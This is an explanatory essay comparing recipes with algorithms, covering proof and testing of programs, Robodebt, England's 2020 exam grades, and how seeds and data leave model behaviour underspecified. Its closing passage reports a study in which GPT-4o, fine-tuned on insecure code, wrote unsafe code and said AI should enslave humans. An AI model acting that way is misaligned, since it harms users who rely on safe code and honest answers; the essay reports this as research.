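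In *The Church-Turing Thesis and Effective Mundane Procedures*, Horsten and Roelants (1995) reply that this makes computing far too easy. The number assigned to each place depends on where we put the zero mark. If we move the mark back by five units, the same object computes f(x) = x + 5. If we can assign numbers to places however we like, the object computes every function, and calling a function computable no longer means anything. They also accuse Cleland of applying her rule inconsistently. If abstract machines can't make sauce because they aren't physical, then moving objects can't do arithmetic, because places and times aren't numbers.

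Horsten and Roelants conclude that Cleland has analysed a different concept from Turing's. Whether a procedure brings about a physical result is a separate question from whether its steps are mechanical. Peterson and Lepage make a similar distinction, calling a procedure "effective" if its instructions are clear and "efficient" if it gives the desired result. A hollandaise recipe is therefore still effective, but not efficient, for somebody who wants to light a fire. They describe an automatic sauce-maker as a Turing machine plugged into a food processor.

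These replies are probably enough to protect the Church-Turing thesis, but they don't address Cleland's observation about the sauce. Peterson and Lepage need two words because steps can be clear without producing the right result.

### What happens on the Moon

Rapaport retells the example with a simplified recipe of eggs and oil. Suppose mixing them produces hollandaise on Earth but a messy mixture on the Moon. Did the recipe fail on the Moon, or did it work but produce something nobody wanted?

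Philosophers disagree about whether the hollandaise program works on the Moon. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a program's instructions determine which program it is, whatever people take its symbols to mean, and Rapaport infers that on this view it works as well there as on Earth. Cleland thinks the program does what it is supposed to do only on Earth. Rapaport thinks that knowing a procedure's goal helps people understand it, but that they can carry it out without knowing the goal. He once followed a teaching assistant's instructions for filling in spreadsheet cells without knowing that he was adding two numbers.

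The same problem arises in arithmetic. Rapaport discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, in which a computer runs Euclid's procedure on the numerals 115 and 20. In base 10, their greatest common divisor is 5. But a user who writes numbers in base 13 means 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. If the machine treats the numerals as base 10 and answers 5, it has carried out a proven algorithm perfectly and given this user a wrong answer.

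Rapaport's colleague Stuart Shapiro suggests writing everything relevant into the stated goal. The recipe then begins "To make hollandaise sauce on Earth", and the program's description includes the base in which it reads numbers. Rapaport compares this to cake mix sold in Denver, a mile above sea level, which he has heard comes with alternative directions. Once the conditions are stated, a programmer can try to prove that the procedure succeeds whenever they hold.

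Stating the conditions is good practice, but it only works if somebody knows which ones to state. A baker who has always worked at sea level has no reason to mention altitude. Somebody also has to check that the conditions hold each time. Rapaport once watched a robot pick up a toy block and drop it because the block was out of position. The program had no feedback from the world, so it carried on. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that one may be able to prove that a computer will execute the instruction to ring a bell, but not that the bell will ring, because a wire may have broken.

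Anyone who relies on a procedure like this therefore needs evidence about the world as well as about the steps. *Recipes, Beyond Computational Procedures* (Tuccini, Corti and colleagues, 2020) traces the limitations of kitchen robots to essential differences between recipes and programs. Relying on a bank's lending model requires similar evidence. The model's arithmetic may be flawless, but whether applicants with high scores repay their loans depends on their jobs, their health and the economy.

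### Two ways to fit machine learning into a kitchen

Engineers use "training recipe" to mean the training procedure together with the data and all the settings that people chose. The term suggests extending the comparison so that the data are the ingredients and the trained model is the dish. In 2015 the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian proposed reversing the comparison, so that learning starts from examples of the result and produces the recipe.

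| In the kitchen | Data as ingredients | Venkatasubramanian's reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | Training data | A new case, such as an X-ray |
| Recipe | Training procedure and settings | Trained model |
| Cooking | Training | Running the model |
| Dish | Trained model | The answer for that case |

The version with data as ingredients explains why the quality of the data matters so much, and why publishing code without data leaves out much of what shaped the model. It also reminds people that somebody chose the data. But a dish is finished when it is served, whereas a trained model has yet to be used for its purpose, which is to give answers about cases that were not in the training data.

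The reversed comparison works better here. The one-weight model from earlier received an ingredient, 2, and a finished dish, 6, and training produced the recipe "multiply by 3". For a language model, the ingredients are the text so far and the dish is the next word. This version also makes clear that no person wrote the steps that lead to a particular answer.

The comparison with a recipe fits less well when a program works on other programs. The University of Toronto course notes joke that no cookbook tells the cook to grind up another recipe and mix it in. Recipes and ingredients are different kinds of thing, but software and data are both abstract, so one program can process another or produce one, as happens in training.

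The reversal can also mislead. Cooks can read recipes, so people may expect to find sensible steps inside the model, but they would find a very long list of numbers. The reversal also suggests that the examples determine the recipe, which the one-weight model's single example did not. The examples can also be flawed. If the doctors who labelled a set of X-rays regularly missed a certain kind of fracture, training may well produce a recipe that reliably misses it too.

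### Habits that don't carry over

Cooks expect the same recipe to give roughly the same dish. A cake-mix company adjusts its product until small differences between kitchens hardly matter. Training a model is less consistent, because two runs that differ only in their random starting numbers can produce models that score equally on a test but behave differently on other cases.

A list of training data also usually reveals less about danger than a list of ingredients does. Someone with a peanut allergy can rely on a biscuit's label because doctors know what peanuts do to her and baking doesn't make them safe. But if a chatbot's training data included forums full of bad medical advice, the chatbot might repeat the advice or warn against it, depending on the rest of the data and how the company trained it. Leaving something out of the data may not remove the danger either. A hiring model can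 disadvantage women even if its data don't record anyone's sex, since the name of a women's college reveals the same information.

A cook can also judge a whole pot of soup from one spoonful, because she has stirred it. A model's answers aren't uniform in this way, and neither are those of much simpler procedures. The altered version of Euclid's algorithm, for example, was far more reliable for some numbers than for others. And unlike a diner tasting oversalted soup, a patient usually can't tell when a computer has misread her X-ray.

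### Real ingredient lists

Researchers and regulators have spent years developing something like food labels for AI. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, in *Datasheets for Datasets*, that every dataset should come with a document in which its creators explain why they made it, how they collected it, what is missing, whether the people in it consented, and which uses to avoid. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with datasheets. But unlike a resistor's datasheet, which describes how the resistor behaves, a dataset's datasheet describes material from which somebody may later build a model.

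*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues presented in 2019, proposes a model card, a document that describes the uses a model's makers intended and gives test results separately for different groups of people. One sample card covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model classified a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A model card is useful because it is closer to a tasting note than to an ingredient list, but it covers only the groups and conditions that somebody thought to test.

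The European Union has since required a kind of ingredient list. Under its AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, and in July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for it. Companies must give the approximate amount of each type of data, name the large public datasets they used, and state whether they used licensed material, data from their own users or text generated by other models. For material scraped from the web, they must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content they took from each, though smaller companies can list fewer. They must also describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

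The template mainly serves people who want to exercise their rights. A newspaper can find out whether a company scraped its website heavily, but a photographer with a small site may not be able to, because her domain could easily fall outside the top 10% and companies don't have to list individual works.

Companies vary widely in how much they disclose beyond what the law requires. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed many of the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index measures only disclosure, so IBM's higher score is not evidence that its models give better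 answers than xAI's.

Documents like these can show where data came from, who had rights in it, and which gaps the makers know about. They are more useful for finding reasons to doubt a model than reasons to rely on it. If the datasheet for a set of chest X-rays states that all the patients were adults, a children's hospital has good reason not to use a model trained on them until somebody has tested it on children. Even if a fifth of the patients were children, the hospital still wouldn't know whether the model reads children's X-rays correctly.

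## Why a known procedure can still give wrong results

Many procedures that involve no learning still sometimes give wrong results, even though a person wrote every step and anyone can read the steps. The uncertainty about a trained model therefore may not come from the learning alone.

### From purpose to machine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a computer system as a series of levels, each of which sets the standard for the one below. One of its examples is a phone app that stops nuisance calls by keeping a list of call centres' numbers and rejecting any call from a number on the list. If the app looks numbers up by binary search, the levels are roughly these:

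| Level | In the app | How it can fail the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop nuisance calls | |
| Specification | Reject a call if its number is on the list | A call centre gets a new number |
| Algorithm | Binary search | The search needs a sorted list, and this one isn't sorted |
| Program | Java code | The code adds two numbers whose sum is too big to store |
| Machine | The phone | A faulty chip gets a calculation wrong |

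A proof usually covers only one of these links. Euclid's proof, for example, shows that his algorithm meets its specification. It doesn't show that a program implements the algorithm correctly, or that the greatest common divisor is what the user needed.

### Binary search

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by tracking two positions, low and high. If the item is in the list, it must lie between them. The procedure looks at the entry halfway between. If that entry is too small, low moves to just after it, and if it is too big, high moves to just before it. Each step halves the range, so a billion entries take about 30 steps. The proof is short. If the item is in the list, it always stays within the range, and the range keeps shrinking until the procedure finds the item or the range is empty.

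Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his 1986 textbook *Programming Pearls*, and tested it too. Joshua Bloch, who had been Bentley's student, wrote a similar one for Java's standard library. Both contained the same bug, as Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, told his readers. It is in the line that finds the midpoint:

mid = (low + high) / 2

Java normally stores a whole number in 32 bits, which can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A sum above the maximum wraps round to the negative end. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 2,000,000,000, their sum is 3,500,000,000, which doesn't fit, so the computer stores 3,500,000,000 − 2³², or −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648. No list has an entry at a negative position, so the Java program stops with an error. In C, the result is unpredictable.

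One repair is to write the line as

mid = low + (high − low) / 2

Now the computer halves the difference of 500,000,000 and adds the result to low, which gives 1,750,000,000. No number in the calculation is larger than high.

The bug only appears in lists of about a billion entries or more, a size hardly anyone could have imagined in the 1980s. It was in Java's library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program, and in the textbook for two decades. Bentley's proof holds for whole numbers, but in Java's 32-bit arithmetic, adding two positive numbers can give a negative result.

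Bloch's first fix for C was also flawed, because it relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined. A reader at Nokia noticed, and in 2008 Bloch corrected the post and joked that now we know the program is correct.

Bloch sensibly advises testing programs as well as proving them correct, but Bentley had done both. His tests missed the bug because he had no reason to try a billion entries, and his proof missed it because he assumed that sums would always fit in an integer variable. A proof that accounted for the 32-bit limit would have exposed the problem.

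### TimSort

The second bug was in the algorithm itself. TimSort, which Tim Peters designed in 2002 for the language Python, is the default way to sort a list in Python, Java and Android. According to de Gouw and de Boer, two computer scientists who helped find the bug, billions of devices and services use TimSort.

TimSort looks for stretches of the list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It stores the lengths of the runs still waiting to be merged, and is meant to keep each one longer than the next two combined. If that rule holds, the lengths grow so fast that even the longest list Java allows would have only about 40 runs waiting at once. Java's programmers reserved space on that basis.

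The rule could break because TimSort checked it only near the end of the queue after each change. For example, the queue might hold runs of lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the runs of 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then stops because 80 is more than 45 + 30 and 45 is more than 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the rule no longer holds.

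De Gouw, de Boer and their colleagues found this in 2015 while trying to prove that Java's version was correct. They had already verified two simpler sorting programs and wanted a harder one. When the proof failed, they worked out why and built a list of 67,108,864 items that made the sort crash, because it needed room for 41 lengths and Java had reserved room for only 40. Ordinary testing was unlikely to find this, since even the smallest list that causes a crash is enormous and has a very unusual structure.

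The researchers offered two repairs. Python adopted the cleaner one, which checks one run further back. Java's developers kept the faulty rule and reserved more space, relying on the researchers' claim that the rule could never fail for two neighbouring runs at once. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) traced this false claim to a small error in the proof and constructed an input that needed room for 50 lengths, but Java's enlarged space held only 49.

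People had written the faulty proof by hand. The team had also used a program called KeY to check a proof about the cleaner repair, and that one has held up. It took more than two million steps, about 5,000 of them supplied by a person. But *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (2019) describes the proof as establishing termination and the absence of exceptions, meaning that the sort always finishes and never crashes. A procedure that returned every list unchanged would also meet that specification.

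### The machine underneath

Even code that has been proved correct can give wrong results on a faulty machine. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the chip returned 1.33374. The errors occurred because a table built into the chip was missing a few entries.

The answer 1.33374 is wrong because Intel meant the chip to divide. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that inspecting a machine can never be enough to settle whether it is malfunctioning. A programmer might even want the wires to melt. So machines, like algorithms, can be correct only relative to a specification.

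### Why reading the code may not settle the matter

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that there is no general method for working out what a program does by reading it, however carefully.

Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has a certain behaviour, if some programs have that behaviour and others lack it. Behaviour means what a program does, such as whether it ever rejects a call. The theorem does not apply to how a program is written, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines, which is easy to check.

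The usual argument adapts the earlier one about greatest common divisors, in which a new program runs some program P to the end before it starts Euclid's procedure. Here, a program B that rejects every call replaces Euclid's procedure. The new program then rejects calls if and only if P stops, so a checker for that behaviour would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The same argument works for other behaviours. If a program that runs for ever counts as having the behaviour, B must be one that lacks it.

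*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) shows that considering only programs that always finish does not avoid the problem.

However, Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The theorem also assumes that there is no fixed limit on the inputs or the running time. If an app has to answer within one second and takes an eleven-digit phone number, somebody could in principle test it on all hundred billion numbers. For programs with more possible inputs, the usual obstacle is the number of inputs, not the theorem. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ possible inputs, so nobody will ever try them all.

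People do prove particular programs correct, including some large ones. *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* (Schmitt and Ulbrich, 2017) reports a proof for another of Java's sorting programs. It also reports that a comment in the source code makes a false claim about how one of the program's loops works, so comments alone are not a reliable reason to trust a program.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof, about 200,000 lines long, relies on the assumption that the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) and the hardware work correctly. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy, addresses part of that assumption with a proof that its translation preserves what the code does.

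### What does a proof about a program establish?

The computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a logic for reasoning about programs in 1969. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, he hoped that people would one day prove the program, the compiler and the hardware correct. They could then rely on the results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". His list starts with the program and leaves out whether the specification describes the right task.

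Ten years later, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that the project was bound to fail. They thought people misunderstand why anyone believes mathematics. In their view, publishing a proof is only a first step, and mathematicians come to trust a theorem after they have explained the proof to colleagues, restated it in their own terms, generalised it and used it elsewhere enough times. Some proofs fail along the way. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese team reached contradictory results about the same object, swapped proofs, and couldn't find a mistake in either.

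They argued that program proofs never go through this process because the proofs are too long and boring for colleagues to want to hear about. In their view, a reader must therefore either take such a proof on faith or reject it. They added that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing, so a proof would soon be out of date.

The paper was popular with people who had never wanted to write proofs. In *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a business manager, called it the first article he had enjoyed in the journal since joining its association in 1973. He wrote that its practical value was to explain why he didn't need to look for proofs of his company's programs.

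Others were less impressed. The page for *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a reply by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in Communications of the ACM, says the paper made excellent observations but forced readers to choose between ignoring verification altogether and accepting a version that only its most naive supporters believed in. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper*, a note for students, says the evidence consists of informal arguments from experience and one short example.

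The most direct reply is that nobody has to read the proof, because a computer can check every step, however tedious. *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list about system safety, agrees that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable but treats this as a minor problem. People still have to trust the checking program, but one checker can serve for many proofs, so it is worth examining closely.

TimSort offers some support to both sides. The proof that failed was a short argument in ordinary mathematics that reviewers could read, the kind De Millo and colleagues preferred, while the machine-checked proof held up. But other mathematicians found the mistake while studying how fast TimSort runs, which is how the 1979 paper describes errors being found. The complaint about change was also fair. The TimSort team reported that small changes to one central condition forced them to redo many of their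 proofs almost from scratch.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that mathematicians can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are abstract, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show what a physical process will do, such as whether a bell will ring. Researchers in the field responded furiously, and some replied that they had never claimed to prove that hardware wouldn't fail.

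Proof is still useful, even if Fetzer seems right about where it stops. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that they had tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. In CompCert, they found mistakes in parts that the proof didn't cover at the time, but after about six years of computer time they had found none in the part it did cover. A proof of this kind holds only if the machine works, but it still removed a type of error that every other compiler they tested had.

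### Robodebt

A procedure can meet its specification and still give wrong results if the specification is wrong. Green and Viljoen (2020), in *Algorithmic Realism*, quote a standard textbook in which an algorithm is a procedure for solving "a well-specified computational problem". This definition leaves the choice of problem to somebody else. Green and Viljoen accept that any system for sharing out water or school funding must simplify the world, and that doing so often makes a problem clearer. Simplifying becomes dangerous when people forget what they have left out.

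Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme later known as Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only income for a longer period, such as a year. The government divided that total evenly across the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and asked them to explain any difference. If they couldn't, it could use the average to calculate a debt.

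Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars over 13 fortnights of work and nothing in the other 13 fortnights of the year. Under an invented but typical rule, an unemployment benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above 100 dollars. She claims it only when she is out of work.

| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
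| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on actual income | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $150 | $150 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |

She received exactly what she was due. But the average makes it look as if she earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight when she had no work, and so was overpaid 450 dollars each time. Over 13 fortnights, that creates a false debt of 5,850 dollars.

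The arithmetic is right and easy to follow. Averaging gives the correct benefit for someone whose pay never varies, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are the very people likely to need the benefit for part of a year. The woman might have to find payslips from several years earlier to clear herself.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. It later agreed to repay or cancel debts worth more than 1.7 billion dollars for over 400,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, so the flaw was already known when officials started using the procedure.

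### The exam grades of 2020

When the pandemic closed England's schools in 2020, the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. It asked Ofqual, the exam regulator, to award grades without them and to keep the national results in line with earlier years. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject from best to worst.

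For most classes, Ofqual's method used the ranking and ignored the teachers' grades. It first predicted what share of a school's pupils should get each grade in a subject:

predicted share = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's pupils who achieved the grade in recent years. The letters q and p adjust for how able the pupils are: q is the share of this year's pupils who would be expected to achieve the grade, based on their earlier exam results and national patterns, and p is the same share for past pupils. The letter r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

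Suppose 10% of a school's history pupils used to get an A. National patterns predict 30% for this year's group and 25% for past ones, and Ofqual has earlier results for 80% of the pupils. The predicted share is 10 + 0.8 × 5, or 14%. In a year group of 50, the top seven would get an A or better, before a final adjustment to the national results. The eighth would get a B even if she deserved an A, because her own work affected her grade only through her place in the ranking. (For simplicity, the example treats "A" as "A or better".)

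Ofqual made an exception for very small classes. Past results are a poor guide when a class has only a few pupils, so it used the teachers' grades, which tended to be generous. It blended the two methods for slightly larger classes. Private schools have more small classes than state schools, and the share of their results at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 at sixth-form and further-education colleges.

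Ofqual published the method on results day, 13 August, in a report of more than 300 pages, so students could read exactly how they had got their grades. The method had lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed and raised about 2%. Protests followed, and four days later the government and Ofqual let students keep their teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

There is a case for what Ofqual did. The teachers' grades would have put about 38% of results at A or above, up from about 25% the year before, which would have been unfair to the pupils of 2019. The method did roughly what ministers had asked, which was to keep results steady across the country. But each pupil expected a grade for her own work. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later blamed "a mutant algorithm", but the algorithm had met its specification, and people objected to the specification itself.

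### Does publishing the source code help?

After a failure of this kind, people often demand the source code. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an organisation to account.

Knowing a procedure isn't enough to trust its result. Suppose a government allocates visas by lottery and publishes the program, which is short and obviously fair. An official could still run it repeatedly until his cousin wins, or secretly run a different program. Applicants who read the code would learn the rule but wouldn't know whether the official had followed it. To check the result, they would also need to know which random numbers and which list of applicants he used.

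In *Trust But Verify*, Deven Desai and Kroll (2017) also point to limits that Turing and Rice discovered. Inspectors cannot determine from the code of every possible program whether it will always behave properly, so they could not comply with a law that required this. Desai and Kroll would rather require organisations to build software that people can test and to keep records of what it did.

Source code is not always necessary for checking a result, either. The woman with the false debt could refute it with her payslips, without seeing the code. Some systems can also supply evidence that lets outsiders check each answer while the code stays secret.

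Disclosing a procedure is still useful, even though it doesn't guarantee correct results. Outsiders were able to find both TimSort bugs because the code was public. Ofqual's report let people see that small classes had escaped the formula, and argue about whether they should have. New York City's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret DNA evidence in criminal cases. In 2016 a judge ordered the city to show the code to a defence expert, who discovered that the program sometimes dropped part of the data from its calculations.

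## Why the training code and data do not fix how a model behaves

The defence expert who read the code of New York's DNA program could see the steps that had analysed the evidence, but the training code of a machine-learning model contains only the steps that searched for its weights. A few developers publish the training data as well, but code and data together usually still allow many different models, which agree on the training examples and disagree on other inputs. A model with two weights shows why.

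### Two thermometers

The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the numbers are readings from two thermometers, on a scale where 0 is an average day, 1 is very hot and −1 is very cold. The model should report the outdoor temperature, which x₁ measures. Both thermometers hang side by side outside while the training data is collected, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal in that data.

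Training works as it did for the one-weight model earlier. After each example, the rule for each weight is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + 0.1(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)xᵢ

Because x₁ and x₂ are equal, training always changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ stays constant. The error is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, and training moves the sum towards 1. The final weights therefore depend on their starting values.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Training error | Answer to (0.5, 0.5) | Answer to (1, −1) |
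|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

If somebody moves the second thermometer into a cold store, the input on a very hot day becomes (1, −1), but the right answer is still 1. Only one of the three models gives that answer. The other two give the answers for an average day and a very cold day, although all three made no errors on the training data and would make none on any test with the thermometers side by side.

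The model's answer to (1, −1) is w₁ − w₂, which training on examples with equal readings never changes, even with a billion more of them. Adding a single example with the input (1, −1) and the answer 1 would determine the weights, because only (1, 0) fits both that example and the others.

A seed sets the starting weights. An engineer who fixes the seed can repeat the run and get the same model, apart from the rounding differences that can also make a chatbot's answers vary. In that strict sense, the code, data, seed and machine together determine the model. But this is little help to someone deciding whether to rely on it. A seed that starts the weights at (0, 1) will produce a model that answers −1 every time, but the seed itself, which might be 42, gives no indication of what the model will do. In this example one can work that out by solving two equations. For a large network nobody knows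 a shortcut, so one has to run the training and see how the model behaves.

Engineers can also remove the dependence on the starting weights with a common setting called weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The difference between the two weights then fades, and every run ends close to (0.5, 0.5). This result comes from the setting, not from any evidence about which thermometer matters, and every run now gives an answer of about 0 for the input (1, −1), which is wrong.

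### The same thing in real models

The first well-known demonstrations used models that are now old and small. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of an added final layer and the order of the examples.

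All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training data. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. Many of the models seem to have learned to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from the same words. That shortcut usually works on the training data, so training did little to correct it.

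The 100 models differed mainly where the training examples didn't settle the answer. On average, any two gave the same answer on 93.1% of the ordinary test pairs, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815. McCoy and colleagues found that the models were also fairly consistent in five of the six main categories of trick sentence.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on fresh data from the same source as the training data. They compare such a recipe to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations.

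One example from D'Amour's team is a standard model of an epidemic rather than a neural network. In this model, β is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on and D is the number of days for which they stay infectious. At the start of an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case numbers determine only that difference. Suppose it is 0.3 per day. Then a β of 1.3 with a D of 1 fits the early data as well as a β of 0.35 with a D of 20. But if nobody changes their behaviour, the model predicts that about 3% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 58% in the second. When the team fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started.

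They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in the seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.1 percentage points. On the same photographs, heavily pixelated, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on pixelated ones. But on photographs with altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the seed matters much more for some changes than for others.

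The medical results are probably more worrying, though the samples were smaller. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Two of them gave similarly trustworthy probabilities on the four types of camera in the training data but behaved quite differently on a fifth. A clinic that bought the fifth camera could not tell from the training recipe which of the two models it had.

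D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from another failure. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a mole they suspect is cancerous, and a model trained on such photographs learned to look for the ink. In that case the shortcut improves the model's score on the training data, so every retrained copy is likely to learn it. The copies can therefore agree with one another and still have learned the wrong thing.

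### Brackets

The closest real example to the thermometers is in Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of round brackets. In the training data, every string to be accepted had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like (()), while every string to be rejected failed both tests. A network could therefore classify all million training examples correctly by either comparing the counts or checking the nesting.

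All 270 networks were right at least 99% of the time on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as ))((, which has equal numbers of each bracket but isn't properly nested. Some networks accepted nearly all of these and others rejected most of them. The number of layers and the amount of weight decay affected whether a network followed the counting rule or the nesting rule, and so did the seed in networks with two or three layers. Weight decay made the results more consistent, but it pushed networks with two layers towards nesting and those with one or three towards counting.

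A few networks accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket, which nobody could have guessed from the examples. This rule is wrong for half of the strings that the networks learned to reject, and the same networks didn't use it on strings like those in training. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. They could often predict which rule a network would follow by looking inside it, but only after training was finished.

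### How much does a seed matter?

Two seeds can produce equally good models that score differently because the test happens to contain questions that suit one of them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each and estimates how much their scores would vary on an unlimited test. The standard deviation of the smaller model's scores was 0.80 percentage points, and would fall to an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test. For the larger model, it would fall only from 2.24 to an estimated 2.08, so some seeds did produce worse models.

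The same issue affects claims that one method beats another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) studied this with simulations in a short workshop paper, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*. They estimate that if seeds alone shift a medical-imaging model's score by about 1%, a 1% advantage over a rival is very weak evidence that the model is better, however large the test. Their figure for the effect of seeds comes from studies with a few hundred patients or fewer, and they expect the effect to be smaller on larger datasets.

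Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks with different seeds to read handwritten digits. For each network, they used a program to try to prove, on 100 images, that no change to the image below a certain size could alter the network's answer. A network's certified robustness is the share of images for which the proof succeeds. Accuracy was about 99.5% for all ten networks, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At the size of change where the networks differed most, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

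This was a small preliminary study, and the contrast is a little weaker than it looks. Le and Cao stopped each run once it reached 99.4% accuracy, so the accuracies were bound to be close. They also limited the proving program to five minutes per image, and running out of time doesn't show that a network is fragile. Still, a proof for one network is weak evidence about another trained the same way, and a company that retrains its model has to run the proofs again.

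Language models behave similarly, though here too the recent evidence on particular behaviours comes from small projects. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million weights, trained with three random seeds on identical data. In 50 trials of questions about its identity, the three versions failed 3, 9 and 18 times. For a later training recipe, the difference in helpfulness between seeds was nearly as large as the range across the project's last fourteen versions. The paper concludes that, at this scale, two seeds are too few to distinguish the effect of a recipe from chance.

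But data did make a clear difference in the same project. An early version recognised dangerous requests about chemical weapons mainly when the wording matched its training examples, and it refused only 34 of 64 requests with new wording. After the team added the kind of example that had been missing, it refused all 64, and such improvements then held across seeds. As the thermometer example suggests, the seed determines what the training examples leave open, so adding a well-chosen example reduces the seed's influence.

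The order of the examples can matter too. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks to do arithmetic with remainders, using only 0.3% of all possible sums. When the examples were reshuffled before every pass, as is usual, test accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. One fixed order of the same examples raised it to 99.5% in fewer than 700 passes, and another order prevented learning altogether. This is a preprint by a single independent researcher about a toy problem, so order may matter much less in ordinary training. But because the examples were the same every time, the result shows that a complete list of the training data can leave out something important.

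### When the data look harmless, or harmful in the wrong way

Two models trained on the same data can behave differently because their random seeds differ. People who read the data may also expect behaviour that none of the models show.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model wrote unsafe code, as anyone who read the examples would have expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were malicious.

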